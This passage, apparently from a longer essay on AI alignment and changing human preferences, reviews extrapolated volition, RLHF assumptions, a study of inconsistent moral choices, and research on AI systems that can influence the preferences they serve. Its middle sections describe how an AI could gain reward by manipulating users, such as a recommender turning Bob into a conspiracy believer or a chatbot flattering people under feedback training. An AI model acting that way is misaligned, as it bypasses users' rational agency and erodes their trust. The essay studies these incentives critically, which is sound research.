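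Yudkowsky later described the basic method in a comment on a forum post by crazy88 and a co-author. The AI would model how a person makes decisions, separate her values from her beliefs, and replace her beliefs with its own more accurate ones. Someone about to drink bleach, thinking it was water, would then choose water. This method would also work for Tom, but Ruth's beliefs about prawns are already correct, so replacing them would change nothing. Yudkowsky warned that an accurate model of human decisions would be messy and that adding knowledge might not be enough.

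A model of what changes people on average would help only a little. The class on the ethics of meat reduced purchases by several percentage points, but an AI couldn't tell from that whether Ruth would be one of the students who changed. Yudkowsky suggested that whole populations may be easier to predict than individuals. An AI might be almost certain that about 80 percent of people would come to agree on something without knowing which people. That could be enough to decide a question for humanity, but not to predict whether Ruth would want to eat meat.

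If the AI asked people how they expect to change, their forecasts would be poor evidence. Students who predicted the outcome of an experiment on fear and dislike got it backwards, and a film about meat changed what people intended to eat without changing what they ate. Many of the women in Lisa Diamond's study were surprised when their attractions changed. The AI could still learn something about Ruth's hopes from her forecasts, but it would have to compare them with what happened to other people in similar circumstances.

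Yudkowsky's measure of distance doesn't solve this problem, because it measures how much explanation a person would need before agreeing with a wish, not how hard it would be for them to change. Ruth would agree at once that she would prefer to like prawns, so that wish is a short distance away, but training her to like them might take months and still fail.

### When a reaction won't change

If a reaction survives every operation the AI is allowed to apply, the AI still can't tell whether it is one of Ruth's deepest values or something these operations can't change. The AI might test which facts the reaction responds to. Ruth's affection for her friend would probably fade if the friend turned out to be cruel, while her disgust at prawns persists even after she learns that the prawns weren't to blame. But this test would misjudge a mother who goes on loving her son whatever he does, because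 most people would consider her love deep rather than a failure to respond to evidence.

The AI could instead side with whatever the person endorses. Arbital seems to do this with a vegetarian who would enjoy pepperoni pizza more than any other. Giving him pepperoni would not help him, so his principle counts for more than his taste. But another of its examples counts against siding with what a person endorses. A man campaigns to ban green shoes and sincerely believes he does it out of goodness. If he saw a printout of his own emotions, he would find a good deal of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and would change his mind.

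The cases are compatible, since the man gives up the campaign by his own judgement. But suppose Ruth saw a similar printout and learned that her view about immigrants came partly from resentment at having once waited years for a council flat. She might be ashamed of the view, or say the resentment was justified. Arbital concedes that extra self-control raises the question of which parts of a person should control which others. A complete scan of Ruth's brain could show how strong each part was and where it came from, but somebody would still have to decide which part should prevail.

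### Acting only where the paths agree

One reply is that the AI doesn't need a single correct path. Yudkowsky's *What I Think, If Not Why* describes combining all the equilibria that humanity might reach and acting on whatever has the most coherent support among them. Where the future is unpredictable, the AI should leave people's options open. In Arbital's example, an AI protects people from extinction because nearly everyone would want that, but lets them choose their own pizza toppings.

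This works well for Ruth's fear of spiders if the paths include exposure or her wishes about herself. If most of the paths only add facts, they will lead to the same conclusion, that she should keep away from both spiders and prawns. Paths can therefore reach the same result because they all leave out the same thing. People's liking for an invented brand survived most attempts to undo it, and an AI that used only the methods that failed would find the liking on every path and might mistake it for a stable value.

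The forum post by crazy88 and a co-author suggests a more flexible method, based on an idea of the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The AI would simulate many versions of Ruth, extrapolated from different moments of her life and along different paths, and let them vote and trade as in a parliament. This would settle their disagreements, but somebody would have to decide which versions to include. That choice would matter because versions who had only read about prawns would vote differently from versions who had spent a year eating them.

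Yudkowsky also suggested that people's distant future selves should find it easier to prevent something than to bring it about, though he was unsure whether to build this rule in from the start. The rule is a sensible precaution against strange results, but it could also give extra weight to disgust, which is a wish to prevent something and is among the reactions that reflection changes least. Unless the AI first removed reactions that people disown, Ruth's nausea could count for more than her wish to enjoy a meal. A majority's disgust at a harmless minority would be more dangerous, because many people in that majority would not disown it.

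Leaving options open isn't neutral either, because if the paths lead to different conclusions about lamb, farmers will go on killing lambs while the AI waits. Forethought thinks that people who never agree might do better by trading. For example, one group could shape the Milky Way as it liked and leave the other galaxies to a group with different values, so that both got most of what they wanted. Trading would help only if nobody made threats to get a better deal, and it wouldn't settle what Ruth herself wants.

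### Letting Ruth decide

The AI could instead ask Ruth to approve each change before making the next. She would gladly agree to spend an afternoon with a spider in a jar. But she would probably refuse anything meant to soften her view about immigrants, because she would think it made her worse. Requiring her approval therefore lets her lose the reactions she dislikes but protects the opinions she is sure of, whether or not they are mistaken. Forethought expects many people to reject their reflective selves' advice in the same way. For example, someone may buy his partner a birthday present even though he suspects that after countless years of ethical reflection he would spend the money on strangers.

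Approval also gives little protection against a long series of small changes. Ruth might approve of each one and end up with values she would have rejected at the start, because every approval after the first comes from someone who has already changed. She could ask to see the final values first, but then her present self could veto anything she might learn along the way. Yudkowsky discusses a similar choice for humanity, in which a "Last Judge" looks at the outcome and can only accept or reject it. He points out that even many abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage if they had seen the present.

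A more cautious approach is to predict very little and let people deliberate for themselves. Yudkowsky recommends something like this between friends. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, a friend should accept his answer, because people are bad at such predictions and too inclined to interfere. An AI that followed this rule would tell Ruth what it knew, offer her the spider or the prawn, and wait to see how she responded.

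This avoids most of the forecasting, and any new preference would come from experiences Ruth actually had. But it is slow, and people left to themselves often don't have the experiences that would change them. In surveys that followed adults for years, most people's opinions changed little, and a phobic person who avoids spiders learns nothing new about them. Ruth would also have only one set of experiences, in an order set largely by chance, so neither she nor the AI would find out whether another order would have led her to different preferences. Forethought adds that whoever holds power early on may make irreversible choices before people finish deliberating, so their conclusions may come too late to matter.

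## How should an AI treat preferences that change, and that it can change?

Even if an AI left every decision to Ruth, it would have to learn her preferences from her choices, and its suggestions would influence what she chose next. Developers of today's language models already face both problems, because they train the models partly on people's choices, and talking to the models can change people's minds.

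In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which predicts the answers people will prefer, and then train the AI to give answers that the reward model scores highly. A newer method, direct preference optimization, trains the AI on the choices without a separate reward model. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that such methods usually assume that preferences stay the same.

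The methods do allow for mistakes. They usually assume that a person picks the better option most of the time and errs more often when the options are close in value. In the most common version, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × its value), where a higher β means fewer mistakes. If lamb is worth 2 points more to Ruth than lentils and β is 1, the formula gives her about an 88 percent chance of choosing lamb. If she values both equally, the chance is 50 percent.

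Suppose Ruth chooses lamb at ten dinners, then becomes vegetarian and chooses lentils at the next ten. A model that assumes one fixed preference will estimate that she likes both equally, though she never did.

### Who should get the kidney?

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026) measured how often people reverse a moral choice. They asked participants which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. Each patient's description contained eight facts, such as years on the waiting list, number of children to support, past violent crimes and the years of life a transplant would add. Participants completed up to five sessions and judged 60 pairs of patients in each. Six pairs came up twice in every session, with the layout shuffled so that people wouldn't recognise them.

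Of the 1,410 participants, 404 passed the attention checks and gave valid answers in at least three sessions. On average, they departed from their own usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair. Someone who tossed a coin every time would depart from their usual answer only about 34 to 38 percent of the time, because whichever answer came up more often would count as the usual one. So 20 percent is high, especially for people conscientious enough to return for several sessions.

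People were most consistent when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient, and changed their answers more when the facts were evenly balanced. Those who considered more facts or took longer to decide were also less consistent. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the changes are not just random noise. But a passing mood or distraction is most likely to change a close decision, so noise could also explain why people were less consistent on harder decisions.

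The researchers looked for real changes of judgement by estimating how much weight each person gave to each fact in each session. If Ruth always cares most about the years of life gained but sometimes misreads a number, her answers will vary while her weights stay roughly the same, but her weights will change if she comes to care more about how long patients have waited. They then used the weights from different sessions to predict choices between 10,000 random pairs of patients, and measured how often the predictions matched, allowing for chance. Agreement was slightly lower for sessions further apart (a correlation of −0.12). Estimates based on 60 choices are rough, so sessions would disagree somewhat even if nobody had changed, but rough estimates alone wouldn't make the disagreement grow with time.

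The researchers then divided people into four groups by how steady their answers and their weights were. Both were relatively steady for 147 people and relatively unsteady for 153. Another 49 had steady answers but changing weights, and 55 had changing answers but steady weights.

People with steady answers increasingly relied on the one fact that mattered most to them. They may have worked out what they cared about, or they may have been tired and taken a shortcut. An AI should presumably follow the change in the first case and ignore it in the second, but both produce the same choices. The answers of the 153 people who were unsteady on both measures are just as hard to interpret. These people may not have made up their minds yet, may have preferred to judge each case afresh, or may have been answering carelessly.

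Keswani and colleagues therefore recommend asking people for their reasons as well as their choices. This may help less than it seems, since *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), the extended version of the paper, reports that people with steady answers tended to rate more facts as important than their choices suggested. The study lasted two weeks at most, so it can't show slow changes. Participants might also think harder if a real patient's life depended on the answer.

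Unsteady people were harder to predict. A small neural network trained on each person's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least steady group than for the steadiest. A version of the language model GPT-2, trained on choices from all the participants, made more errors overall, but the gap between the groups was 5 points. Some of these errors may come from randomness in people's answers. If a person gives her less usual answer to a question 20 percent of the time at random, even a perfect model of her will be wrong that often. In three of four tests, predictions for the least steady group also got worse over time, which is a better sign that their preferences really changed.

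Developers can give recent choices more weight, which suits real changes of mind, or use training methods that tolerate random errors. If they gave more weight to the recent choices in Ruth's 20 dinners, they would correctly conclude that she now prefers lentils. But that conclusion would be wrong if she had eaten lentils only because the butcher was closed.

### An AI that alters the preferences it serves

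An AI might try to change people's minds, unlike the researchers in the kidney study. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) discusses agents that manipulate how they acquire their values. For example, an AI that must do whatever Ruth asks for tomorrow has a reason to persuade her today to ask for something easy.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the problem a mathematical form. Reinforcement learning normally uses a fixed reward function, which gives the AI points for what it does. In the paper's version, the points also depend on a person's state of mind, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the AI's actions can change that state. The AI counts as influencing her if her state of mind develops differently than it would have if the AI had done nothing.

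Suppose an AI plans Ruth's dinners for two evenings. Her preferences are θ₀ at the start, θ₁ after the first dinner and θ₂ after the second. If r(θ, a) is how many points dinner a is worth to someone with preferences θ, there are at least three ways to score dinners a₁ and a₂:

- by her initial preferences: r(θ₀, a₁) + r(θ₀, a₂)
- by her current preferences: r(θ₀, a₁) + r(θ₁, a₂)
- by her final preferences: r(θ₂, a₁) + r(θ₂, a₂)

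Each evening the AI can serve Ruth either lentils or lamb, and the lamb comes with an article that makes sheep farming sound kinder than it is. As long as Ruth has doubts about eating meat, lentils are worth 2 points to her and lamb −1. Suppose one article is enough to remove her doubts. From then on, lamb is worth 6 points to her and lentils 0.

| Dinners | Initial preferences | Current preferences | Final preferences |
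|---|---|---|---|
| Lentils, lentils | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Lentils, lamb | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Lamb, lentils | 1 | −1 | 6 |
| Lamb, lamb | −2 | 5 | 12 |

If we score both evenings by Ruth's initial preferences, the AI's best option is to serve lentils twice and leave her doubts alone. If we use her current preferences, serving lamb twice is slightly better, because her enjoyment on the second evening outweighs her guilt on the first. If we use her final preferences, lamb twice is much better, because she then judges both evenings without doubts.

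Now suppose the choice is between an omelette, worth 2 points, and prawns, worth −5, which come with an article about the virus. Ruth's disgust is resistant, so the article doesn't change her preferences and all three scores are the same. Two omelettes score 4 points, one omelette and one plate of prawns −3, and two plates of prawns −10. The AI has no incentive to manipulate her, but also none to help her lose a reaction she doesn't want.

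The scores differ again if repeated exposure would eventually work. Suppose Ruth would have to eat 20 plates of prawns, at −5 points each, before prawns were worth 6 points to her. By her current preferences, the AI scores 140 points less over those 20 meals than it would by serving omelettes, then 4 points more at each later meal, so exposure scores higher overall only if the AI is planning more than 55 meals. By her initial preferences, exposure always scores lower than omelettes. By her final preferences, even the plates that made her gag are worth 6 points each, so exposure scores higher within the first 20 meals. None of these scores depends on whether she agreed to the exposure.

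Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not explicitly include preferences about preferences. Adding them would take some care. Suppose Ruth's initial preferences set the score, but the AI also gets a one-time bonus of more than 140 points for ridding her of her disgust at prawns. It would train her to love prawns and then never serve them again, because they would still score −5 under her initial preferences.

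### Which score do real systems use?

Carroll and colleagues think that recommendation systems trained by reinforcement learning come closest to serving current preferences, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. In their example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. The AI loses 100 points for showing him the first one, but seeing it turns him into a believer, and the AI earns 100 points for each one after that. After the third, the AI's total is positive.

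Training a chatbot on human feedback is more like satisfying people's final preferences, because they judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them. These comparisons simplify how the systems work, but they could help explain why chatbots flatter people.

Serving a person's initial preferences is also risky. If Bob already believes in conspiracies when the AI starts, the AI has a reason to keep him believing, and to convert him back if he ever stops. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An AI serving his initial preferences would push him into that life and keep him there.

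Making the AI plan less far ahead can help. If it had only one dinner to plan and served Ruth's current preferences, it would choose lentils. But some manipulation works immediately, as clickbait does, and only a system that looks further ahead can take into account the trust it loses as a result.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of scoring and find a problem with each. One uses a single privileged set of preferences, as extrapolated volition does, but somebody has to choose that set. Another uses the preferences a person would have developed without the AI, which in Ruth's case would probably still include her disgust at prawns.

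Under the most cautious rule, the AI may act only if every version of the person that could result would rate the action at least as highly as the AI doing nothing. If Ruth would otherwise have eaten lentils, this rule stops the AI from soothing away her doubts, because the Ruth who still has doubts gives two lamb dinners −2 points and two lentil dinners 4. But the rule also forbids the course of prawns, even if she asks for it, unless her wish to lose the disgust outweighs 20 horrible meals.

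### Did the person direct the change?

People face choices like this even without AI. *Choosing for Changing Selves I* gives the example of someone deciding whether to become a parent. She expects that having a child would change her values, and she doesn't know whether to rely on her present values or her future ones.

In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* (2023), Nora Ammann argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. She judges a change's legitimacy by how far the person directs it and remains able to slow, stop or redirect it, not by whether the new value is good.

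Ammann compares three people who come to love jazz. One suspects he is missing something and spends weeks listening closely and going to concerts. Another joins a cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love jazz. Ammann considers the first change legitimate and the second illegitimate, though both people end up loving the same music. The third watches whatever videos a recommendation system offers and gradually becomes obsessed with jazz. Ammann considers this case unclear, because nobody forced him to watch, but he didn't set out to change and the system may have exploited his weaknesses.

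By this test, an AI may help Ruth overcome her disgust if she asks for gradual exposure and can stop at any point. It must not hide prawns in her soup, even if that would work faster. The AI could also fail her by being too accommodating. If it left prawns off every menu it showed her because she never orders them, she would have fewer chances to change.

The test is less useful for deciding which of Ruth's existing preferences to respect. She didn't direct the change that made prawns disgusting to her in one night, but she didn't direct how she came to love lamb as a child either. An AI shouldn't disregard her love of lamb just because she never chose it.

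A person's wanting a change and being free to stop may not be enough reason for an AI to help. Many of the Mormon men in Dehlin's survey wanted to change their sexual orientation. Ammann could say that any fear of losing their families made this wish less free, but even without that fear, an AI should not have helped them, because such attempts almost never work. Before helping, an AI therefore needs both the person's consent and evidence that the method works.

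### What would a good assistant do?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want developers to stop treating preferences as the target of alignment. They argue that people construct preferences from their values and reasons, so a record of what someone prefers leaves out why she prefers it. They think an AI should instead follow standards that suit its role and that the people it affects would agree on. A general-purpose assistant, for instance, should behave as a good assistant would.

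On this view, the right response to Ruth's disgust depends on the AI's job. If it orders her groceries, it should leave out the prawns and not ask why she dislikes them. If it provides therapy, it should ask whether she wants to get over her disgust. A general assistant might mention gradual exposure if she complained about missing out at dinners. The AI would not have to decide in any of these roles whether the disgust belongs to her true values.

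Her doubts about lamb are harder to deal with, because people disagree about what a good assistant would do. Some would want it to remind her of the doubts whenever she ordered lamb, and others would call that nagging. A majority's disgust at a minority could also influence the standards for a good assistant. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour agreement over adding up preferences. Agreement offers the minority some protection, as long as they can refuse.

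### What AI companies ask of their models

The guidelines AI companies publish are closer to standards for a role than to a formula for satisfying preferences. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. It asks Claude to consider users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, without being paternalistic. It is acceptable for users to rely on Claude in ways they "would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it.

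Reflection plays a much smaller role here than in Brandt's or Railton's theories. The phrase applies to a user's reliance on Claude, not to everything the user wants. Askell and colleagues also tell Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. Joe Carlsmith, one of the two lead authors, had argued in 2021 that people may overrule their idealized selves.

They also forbid manipulation, which they define as trying to influence someone "through illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency". Claude may use evidence, demonstrations, good arguments and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant. Most of these work through reflection, which has little effect on disgust. Claude could still help Ruth without manipulating her by explaining gradual exposure and planning the steps with her, because she would know what the steps were for and decide whether to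 take them.

OpenAI gives its models less room to judge what would be good for people. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, and that its models shouldn't pursue it on their own initiative. They should follow a chain of command that includes OpenAI's rules and developers' and users' instructions. The company gives respect for human autonomy as a reason. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* adds that models should help users make their own best decisions and avoid steering them with an agenda. If Ruth asked such a model for recipes without prawns, it should provide them without trying to work out what she would want after ideal reflection. This protects her from unwanted attempts to change her, though she might not learn that treatment exists unless she mentioned the problem.

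*Who's in Charge?* (2026) sets out criteria for recognising when a chatbot has distorted someone's values. The criteria exclude cases where the AI helps a user put into words a value she already held, where it corrects a factual mistake and her values adjust naturally, and where she engages with the AI's view but reaches her own conclusions. The last case may be difficult to judge from a conversation. If a misleading article had removed Ruth's doubts about lamb, she would probably say she had thought it over and made up her own mind.
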